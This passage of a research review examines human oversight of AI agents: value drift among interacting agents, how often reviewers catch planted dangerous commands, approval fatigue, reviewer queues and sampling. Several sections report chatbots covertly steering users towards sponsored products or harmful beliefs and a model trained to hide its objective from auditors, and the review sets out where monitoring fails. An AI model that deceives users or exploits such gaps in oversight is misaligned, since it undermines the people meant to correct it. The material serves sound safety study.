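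They tested the agents after every round. One test used 50 harmful requests, each with a machine-generated string of characters designed to make the model comply, and scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Another used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which check whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In the reinforcement learning system, the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, the attacks succeeded more often, and truthfulness fell. The memory system lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

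The direction of the change fits the prediction, but the evidence is thin. A score of 3.6 out of 5 is already poor, so the attack was already working well when the agents had not yet learned anything from one another. The tests also measure only resistance to attack and factual accuracy, so they provide little evidence about what the agents favour when nobody is attacking them. Both systems were isolated, and there was no matched group with a reviewer, a rule checker or fresh human text, so the decline could come from isolation or from extra training of almost any kind.

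A control of this sort exists for a related experiment. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, trained a larger Qwen model on posts from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and then trained another copy on the same quantity of posts from Reddit, where people write. Before this training, the model scored 36.6% on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA. Afterwards it scored as follows:

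| Training text | Light training | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook posts, mostly by agents | 23.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Reddit posts by people | 20.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

Human text did about as much damage as agents' text. The comparison with the trilemma experiment is indirect, because those agents trained on questions they set each other rather than on forum posts. Still, the result suggests that a fall in truthfulness after extra training is weak evidence that the absence of people caused it. It also complicates the remedy of mixing in outside data, because that data has to reflect the standard the agents are supposed to keep, and text doesn't do so just because humans wrote it.

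### Was Moltbook a society without people?

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Wang and colleagues describe it as a representative closed system and draw most of their examples of decay from it. Agents turned a joke religion about lobsters, "Crustafarianism", into a body of doctrine. When one agent started a thread on destroying human civilisation, others added details and called it hypothetical analysis. Another agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating a stock compliment about software architecture.

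But people were involved throughout. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers at Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people steered the agents. The software behind most of the agents activates them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so evenly spaced posts suggest automation, while irregular ones suggest that someone is prompting the agent. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were ambiguous.

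Li was able to check the method after a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that came back in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if their owners were paying closer attention. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, which included the religion and the anti-human manifestos, started with a clearly autonomous agent.

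The timing of posts is only indirect evidence of human influence and probably understates it. An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be following a person's script, because owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) also found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Their keyword search classed 9.92% of posts as favourable to humans and 0.47% as hostile, so the alarming threads were far from typical.

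The trilemma paper's observations about replies are more reliable. When a post tried to manipulate other agents, Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 7.5% of the responses warned about or reported it, while 17% discussed it as an interesting philosophical position. Even if a person started a thread, the agents that joined it did little to correct it.

Moltbook therefore can't show what happens to agents without people. It was closer to a mixed system in which thousands of owners each steered their own agents, with no shared standard, so it is useful evidence about how much human involvement achieves by itself. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 Moltbook agents over nearly five months and measured how varied their posts were. An agent's posts within a week were about 0.49 apart, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts are about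 0.89 apart. This distance fell by 0.013 a week over an agent's first four weeks. Reddit users' posts were more varied to begin with and showed no such decline.

Some agents' topics narrowed less than others'. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that owners of the more varied agents cared more about originality and gave their agents broader material. The two groups differed little in how often they intervened, with 69% of owners of more varied agents changing something at least weekly, against 61% of the others. Owners in both groups noticed the repetition, but some didn't mind it. The samples are small, and perhaps owners came to value variety because their agents were varied. The result also concerns the range of topics, and an agent can be repetitive without having bad values. Still, it suggests that the effect of human participation depends on what people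 look for and what they supply, and that frequent contact won't make up for a lack of either.

### Drift without retraining

The persona study, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, suggests that agents with fixed parameters do not drift quickly just by talking. In it, three models played about 1,200 personas based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll, and debated subjects such as farm water limits and the retirement age. Each persona took part in about six conversations and carried a memory from one to the next. A separate model judged which values each persona expressed.

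Under the stricter scoring, only 44% of GPT-4o's personas, 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 32% of Gemma-4-E4B's expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations. Far fewer personas changed afterwards (1.9%, 3.9% and 6.4%, respectively) than failed at the start. Part of the early failure came from the personas' biographical details. In a smaller test with 82 personas, removing details such as age, country and religion raised GPT-4o's score to 71%.

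The overall mix of values changed much more. Based on the survey sample, 10.3% of personas were assigned both traditional values and a strong concern with economic and physical security. By the end, 18.4% of GPT-4o's personas and 39.2% of Gemma's had this combination.

For the refund team, this means an alarm that compares each agent with its own first week could fail to go off while most of the agents misapplied the policy. Somebody has to compare them with the policy itself, preferably before they start work. The low drift rates also don't guarantee that agents' values will stay stable for months, because six conversations is a short history and a persona in a prompt may be easier to ignore than values instilled by training.

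Groups can also settle on something that none of their members preferred. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied this with a naming game, in which agents talk in pairs and try out labels for the same object. In Tanaka's model, each agent holds a probability for every label. A speaker picks one label at random according to its probabilities, and the listener shifts a fraction α of the way towards it. If an undecided speaker could transmit "half Dog, half Cat", an undecided listener wouldn't move. But it has to name one label, and the listener takes the accident as evidence. Starting from perfect indecision, the expected rise in agreement from one exchange is

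(α² / *N*²) × (1 − 1/*K*),

where *N* is now the number of agents, *K* is the number of labels, and agreement is the sum of the squares of the group's average probabilities.

In a group 100 times larger, each exchange therefore gives a push 10,000 times weaker. Luck matters less in large groups, so any slight preference that the agents share can have more influence on the outcome. Tanaka saw both effects with GPT-4o. When 8 agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner changed from run to run, but with 800 agents, "Cat" won consistently.

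Refund agents could converge in the same way on what "unreasonably late" means. A team of eight might settle on three days or five by chance, and a team of 800 would probably adopt whichever the underlying model slightly favours. The retailer would not have made the choice in either case. But the labels in Tanaka's game have no right answer, whereas the retailer could write a single definition, which would remove most of the ambiguity that this kind of drift depends on.

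How hard such a convention would be to change depends on what maintains it. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, reserve the word "norm" for a pattern that agents maintain by rewarding or punishing one another, and that could have differed in another group under similar conditions. They propose removing the agents' means of reward and punishment to see whether the pattern disappears. Tanaka's game has no explicit rewards, so it shows convergence but not yet a norm in this sense. If agents only share a habit, new instructions may be enough to change it. But if they penalise those who deviate and a supervisor corrects five agents out of fifty, the other forty-five may pressure those five to revert.

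Some shifts in a group's values would do far more harm than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents and told them to hold or to lack one of ten basic human values. The agents had to earn resources from three shared workplaces to survive, and they could give each other gifts or attack each other. When every agent lacked benevolence or concern for security, the community quickly collapsed. Changing how much they valued conformity made almost no difference. For benevolence, survival changed abruptly when only about a quarter of the agents lacked it, so an average score for the whole team could look acceptable just before a collapse. The researchers imposed the values from the start, so the experiment shows how much harm drift might do but not how likely it is.

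In a longer simulation, *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five towns for 15 days with the same roles and rules and let behaviour develop by itself. Four towns used a single model each, and one mixed several. The results ranged from stable government by debate and vote to the loss of the whole population, and the towns had visibly diverged within the first week. Models also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. Each condition had only one town, so some of the divergence may be the kind of luck that Tanaka describes. The agents had live news, weather and internet access, so the towns were not isolated in the trilemma's sense. Outside information alone didn't keep all of them stable.

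### Adding people to the group

No published study appears to have directly tested whether adding people to a group of learning agents makes the group's values drift less. The closest studies vary the mix of people and agents but measure creativity, variety or wording.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), networks of people, GPT-4o or an equal mixture of both rewrote short stories over 25 rounds, with each participant building on a neighbour's version. Stories in the AI-only networks were the most varied at first, but their diversity then fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the mixed networks, diversity rose by 0.098 and finished the highest of the three. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports a similar gap in a word-guessing game, where 58% of the guesses in mixed groups were different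 words, compared with 37% in AI-only groups.

These results favour mixed groups on one part of the trilemma, the narrowing of outputs within the safe range. They are not evidence about whether outputs become unsafe, since a group can be both inventive and harmful. Readers rated the AI-only stories as the most creative, so the extra variety didn't make the mixed groups' stories better.

A further experiment suggests that the proportion of people matters. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 participants spent 40 rounds describing an abstract shape to random partners. With 3 agents and 21 people, the group agreed on a description more strongly than groups of people alone did, and the agents tended to adopt the people's terms. When a third of the group were agents, agreement fell by 23%. With 18 agents and 6 people, agreement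 recovered, but the group used the agents' vocabulary of triangles and squares instead of the rabbits that people tended to see. When agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved towards the agents' descriptions more than the agents moved towards theirs.

The people in that experiment were ordinary participants with no authority, so the result is weak evidence about a manager who writes the agents' instructions. It is more relevant to a company that hopes to keep fifty agents from drifting by adding a few employees to their conversations. Chen and colleagues also told agents in the one-third groups to adopt more of their partners' wording. This reduced the agents' influence on the underlying concepts, relative to their influence on vocabulary, by 43%, and the groups still reached about as much agreement as before.

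A direct test of value drift would start with several identical groups of learning agents. One would receive nothing from outside, while others would get a stored policy, fresh human text, or a reviewer whose refusals feed into training. After every round, all the groups would face the same unseen refund cases, including many rare ones. Halfway through, the retailer would change its policy without updating the stored copy. If the reviewed group stayed closer to the standard than the stored-policy group from the start, the reviewer would be contributing something that a written policy doesn't. If the two groups diverged only after the change, the reviewer would be keeping the standard up to date, which a company could also do by having someone revise the policy every few months.

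## How often do people catch an agent's harmful or faulty actions?

A reviewer's refusals can keep agents close to a standard only if the reviewer notices faults. Approval rates don't show how often that happens, so researchers have to plant known faults and count how often people catch them. Three experiments published in 2026 did this and found overall catch rates of 14%, 39% and 60%. Much of the difference seems to come from what the reviewers could see and how many approvals they had already given.

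### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the largest of the three. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one of Claude Code's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

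Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command they were shown. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had blocked.

With so many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the figure applies to other people. The testers had no work of their own at stake, so they had less reason to read a command than an engineer whose company's database it would delete. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and many dangerous commands in real work are less obvious than the planted ones.

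Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it benefits if customers let agents run longer without interruption. Its account of the experiment omits how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points. But the experiment compared one company's classifier with people who had little reason to care about the outcome, and the gap might well be narrower for engineers protecting their own systems.

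The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop. But Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command, so the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. If fatigue is the cause, a supervisor who approves refunds all day will usually catch harmful actions at something like the lower rate.

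### How people treat prompts in daily use

In ordinary use, as noted earlier, people reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Neither figure measures how often people catch harmful or faulty actions. Most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design. People may reject plans more often partly because plans arrive less often than permission prompts and give the reader something to disagree with.

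Many users no longer see some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically approve certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and many of those rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. The share of users who had ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands was 62%. These choices mean people review fewer actions, but they don't lower the share of harmful actions people catch among those they review.

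*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting that some users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information (at least six reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains, so even an attentive reviewer could not judge the risk from the prompt alone.

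A catch rate can be low because reviewers are tired or because they can't tell what a command does. Fewer prompts would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

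About 77% of respondents also said they look harder when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If people really work like this, a 97% approval rate is much less worrying, because they read the dangerous requests carefully. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have triggered this scrutiny, and people who have stopped reading the prompts can't notice an unusual one.

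Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve only because they are tired. This supports the earlier concern about agents that learn from careless approvals.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on the severity scale described earlier and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (7 or more out of 10) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

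This evidence is more realistic than the experiment, but the comparison is weaker. Users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because they were working on something dangerous, such as a live database. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions at three times the rate of manual ones, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall (3 × 2.4 is 7.2, against 6.3). And because the grader was a model, it might have overlooked the same kinds of harm that the classifier did, which would make auto mode look safer than it was.

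Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Examining one important change is different from answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

### Requests in plain language

People did far better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and the tidying-up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

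The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions. In the off-switch example, where one action in 20 does serious harm, a reviewer with these rates would add about 2.4 in value per action, not counting her time. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, as in the other experiment, and wrongly blocked as many required actions as the first would add about 0.1, which is almost nothing.

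Yan's participants had no real accounts or money at risk either, so a lack of personal stakes can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. Other differences probably matter more. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday words and included the sum, recipient or data involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third were overreach, so participants had little time to get used to approving. They had also just answered questions about similar actions, which may have made them more alert.

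A second group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The table compares how often the two groups approved each unrequested action when a prompt appeared.

| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
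|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Delete an old work timesheet for good | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

One difficulty with the measure is that Yan counts any action outside the task as overreach, whether or not the user would regret it. The airport call counts because nobody had asked for it, but it looks helpful, and many users would be glad of it. Without the call, the first group's catch rate rises to 68%.

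The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of all overreach, including the actions that their "never" rules stopped automatically, compared with 60% for the people who didn't write rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

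Writing a rule that governs a whole class of actions is a small form of value correction. When participants could write such rules, most wrote ones that sent actions back to them for review, and they then reviewed less strictly than people who had written no rules. A retailer that asks its supervisors to set policy for refund agents might likewise get a policy that mostly requires the agents to check with a supervisor, who then reviews less strictly.

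### Faults in finished work

Reviewers often see an agent's work only when it is complete, and must then judge whether it is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

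Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager couldn't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

In 65 of the 71 misses, the participant did something beyond the compulsory check. Often it was the wrong check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to work out a customer's balance from a list of charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not reveal this fault, but a test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

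Effective review therefore took several steps, and some participants failed at each one. They examined risks specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. In five of those 35, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't see what it meant. Participants recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

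The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, which is one reason to worry about people losing skills they no longer practise. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Feedback may have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but they were better at recognising a defect when they saw one. Practice may also explain some of the gain.

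Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a single correct task came in between. If one success is enough to make people less vigilant, reliable agents will be especially hard to supervise, because each fault will follow a long run of good work. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled the rate. Across the whole experiment, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive.

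Developers' accounts of their work suggest that passing checks reassure people just as much outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent run, and many relied on shortcuts when reviewing its work. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. They skimmed its output for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject.

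The first shortcut fails to catch the kind of fault that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. The second makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because reviewing a plan carefully protects the user only if the agent then follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as a necessary way to cope with more output than anyone can read. The developers also varied their effort with the stakes. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

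The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so developers may now have more reason to watch them, or less time to do it. The interviews can't show how many faults each shortcut lets through, but they show that habits which failed in the experiment are normal practice among skilled developers.

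### Noticing that the aim is wrong

All three experiments tested whether reviewers caught a planted bad action or broken piece of code. They did not test whether people notice that an agent has the wrong aim when each of its decisions is defensible and only the pattern reveals the problem.

A few studies come closer by testing whether people notice that the chatbot they are using has a hidden aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book, either through ordinary search or by talking to a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to push those books, 61.2% of its users chose one, but only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. When they also told it to hide this, 14.6% did.

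In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people asked AI agents for advice on money or personal conflicts. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative agent found it helpful. Between 8% and 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, depending on the subject and the type of agent. Nobody asked them directly about motives, so more may have been suspicious.

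Warnings help a good deal. In an experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was steering them towards a harmful belief. People who saw no warnings rated how well-intentioned it was at 5.02 out of 7 on average, and their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards its goal on a 100-point scale. Beliefs moved only 3.3 points in a second group, which saw labels naming the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives. Even these users questioned the chatbot's motives only about one-sixth as often as they disputed its claims.

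The labels were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan, which a real supervisor of a deceptive system wouldn't have. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. So Smith and colleagues show that people can resist a wrong aim once they are told about it, but finding it is difficult.

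Shoppers and advice-seekers are also poorly placed to find it, because each of them sees only one conversation. A supervisor with records of many conversations could do better without being more perceptive. In the bookshop experiment, anyone with the sales figures and the list of sponsored titles would have seen that the sponsored fifth of the catalogue was getting three-fifths of the choices. This favours the auditor over the approver for correcting values, provided the auditor knows what to count.

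*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues that comes closest to a test of professional auditors. One team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then examined the model's behaviour, internal workings and training data. Several found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to that data failed. A retailer that rents a commercial model usually can't see its training data either.

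## How many agents can one person review?

A catch rate covers only the actions a reviewer sees, and in a busy team she may see few of them. Suppose each of the retailer's fifty refund agents takes 12 consequential actions an hour, such as paying a customer or closing a complaint, for a total of 600. A supervisor who needs a minute for each can review 60, or 10%. Even if she never missed a fault, 90% of the faulty actions would go ahead unreviewed.

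Reading everything would take at least ten supervisors working without a break. At $30 an hour each, they would add 50 cents to the cost of every action. The retailer may think that worthwhile for a $400 refund, but probably not for a $5 one.

### Why the backlog keeps growing

The retailer could keep one supervisor and make every action wait for her review. Each hour, 600 actions would join the queue and she would review 60. By the end of an eight-hour day, 4,320 actions would be waiting, and she would not reach the last of them for another nine working days.

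*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes are costly, gives the general rule:

Qₜ₊₁ = max(0, Qₜ + Aₜ − K).

Here Qₜ is the review time that the backlog needs at the start of a period, Aₜ is the review time that new arrivals need, and K is the time the reviewers have. If Aₜ exceeds K on average, the backlog grows without limit. If the volume of work keeps growing at a steady rate, the share that people can review shrinks towards zero. If a retailer's volume doubled every year, one supervisor's coverage would fall to 5% after a year and 2.5% after two.

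Delays become serious before the supervisor reaches her limit. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents, treats requests for approval as a standard queue, in which requests arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others. For one reviewer who averages 60 reviews an hour, the standard formula gives these waits:

| Requests per hour | Share of her time in use | Average wait before review |
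|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 59 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

*Queue & AI* (2026) describes how AI can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait, because a few failures come back as long repairs. A manager who looks only at average review times can miss the longer wait. Suppose five tasks an hour reach a clerk, who takes ten minutes over each. With AI, 19 tasks in 20 need two minutes of checking, but the other needs 100 minutes of repair. The clerk's average time falls to 6.9 minutes, but the average wait rises from 25 minutes to 49 because tasks queue behind the long repairs.

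When actions arrive faster than the supervisor can review them, the agents can wait, some actions can go through unread, or she can speed up. To read all 600, she could spend only six seconds on each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists much the same outcomes for groups of coding agents: queues stall, teams weaken the approval rule, or reviewers skim.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can properly review. Reviewers start to trust the output by default, approve by reflex or stop paying attention. Saturation can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious failure gets through. Skimming is probably the hardest form to detect, because a log full of six-second approvals looks like complete coverage. When agents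 stall, people complain, and when actions go unread, there is a gap in the records. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known faults in the queue, then comparing what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time.

### Lessons from supervising robots

Engineers asked a similar question about robots more than twenty years ago. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimated how many robots one person can keep usefully busy with the formula

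fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and interaction time is how long the person spends on the robot. If a refund agent acts every five minutes and each action takes a minute to read, the fan-out is 5, so fifty agents need ten people, as before.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula by having people race to search mazes with 18 simulated robots. Robots that stopped at the first obstacle had an average fan-out of 1.5. Robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles had a fan-out of 5.1, which rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. When the simplest robots went three times as fast, they reached the next obstacle sooner, and fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, meaning people could no longer keep even one robot moving all the time.

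Interaction time includes deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out what has gone wrong and giving the command. Olsen and Wood expected the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots rises, so a supervisor who switches among fifty agents may need more than a minute per action. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, raised the effort per robot by 25% to 46%. Showing the order, the policy and the payment side by side might therefore let the supervisor review noticeably more actions.

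Later estimates are similar in size. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. *FleetScape* (2026) uses the formula to choose the size of drone fleets. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for between 5 seconds at take-off and 51 seconds when replanning a route, which gives roughly ten drones per person.

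These figures may be too high for agents, because fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep busy, and they may be able to keep fewer of them safe. A robot in the maze stopped when it was stuck and did no harm while it waited, but a refund agent that misreads the policy keeps issuing refunds.

### Do longer tasks help?

Better agents can work for longer before they need a person. This lengthens their activity time and might let one person review more of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks this ability by estimating a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in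 March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is rather than how long the agent runs, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Suppose an agent finishes a 27-hour task five times faster than a person, in 5.4 hours, and checking the result takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand, or 2.7 hours. The fan-out is 5.4 / 2.7 = 2. For a 54-hour task, both times double, so the fan-out is still 2.

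Longer tasks therefore let one person supervise more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than working time. Faster agents reduce the number one person can supervise (the fan-out), as faster robots did. If the agent worked ten times faster than a person, the fan-out would fall to 1.

Analysts disagree about how well METR's figures describe ordinary work. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that for tasks agents complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33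 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If Naam is right, agents come back to people sooner, with smaller pieces of work. That affects how to plan a reviewer's day, but not the fan-out in the example, because the length of the task cancels out.

### What a 10% sample can catch

Partial review does much better against some faults than others. Suppose the supervisor reads a random 10% of actions and catches 40% of the faulty ones she reads, about the rate that programmers achieved on silent defects. She then has a 4% chance (0.10 × 0.40) of catching any particular harmful act, such as an agent's attempt to publish customers' bank details.

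Now suppose the agents have a bad habit, such as refunding late returns whenever the customer mentions writing a review. If the coverage is *v*, the catch rate is *d* and the fault occurs *n* times, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − *vd*)ⁿ.

With *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. The first catch comes after 25 occurrences on average (1 / 0.04). If each wrong refund costs $40, the retailer loses about $1,000 before anyone notices. It can then search its records for similar cases.

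The result depends on the type of fault. With 10% coverage, the lowest and highest catch rates from the silent-defect tasks compare with 40% as follows:

| Catch rate | Chance of catching a single act | Chance of at least one catch in 100 | Average number of occurrences up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8% | 55% | 125 |
| 40% | 4% | 98% | 25 |
| 75% | 7.5% | Over 99.9% | 13 |

The formula assumes that the supervisor has an independent chance of catching a fault each time it occurs, which is false if she has a blind spot. Suppose her 40% catch rate means that she always recognises four kinds of fault in ten and never recognises the other six. A habit repeated 100 times then has only a 40% chance of being caught, and repeating it 1,000 times would make almost no difference. A second supervisor with unrelated blind spots would raise the chance to 64% (1 − 0.6²), while more hours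 from the first would add very little. The sample also has to be random, because a supervisor who reads only Monday morning's refunds will miss a habit that appears only at weekends.

A sample can also reveal faults that appear only when many decisions are looked at together. The supervisor reads 480 decisions in an eight-hour day. Suppose the customer mentioned a review in 48 of them, and the agents paid 75% of those claims but only 50% of the rest. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance, so she would have reason to investigate.

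Sampling can therefore support value correction even when coverage is far too low for action review. An agent with a wrong aim tends to repeat the same error, and the retailer can usually tolerate discovering it on the twenty-fifth occasion, unless the first does irreversible damage.

### Reviewing plans

If nobody can read 600 actions an hour, a company can change what it asks people to read. But companies automate for speed, and a safeguard that makes agents wait may cancel the benefit. Cheng and Cheng write that continuous human intervention would negate the efficiency gains of automation, so they propose selective review.

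*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an essay in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, argues that step-by-step approval is only one safeguard among several. The writer found Claude Code's permission requests tedious and often hard to understand, and soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands. But organisations rarely supervise people step by step either. For important decisions, someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out.

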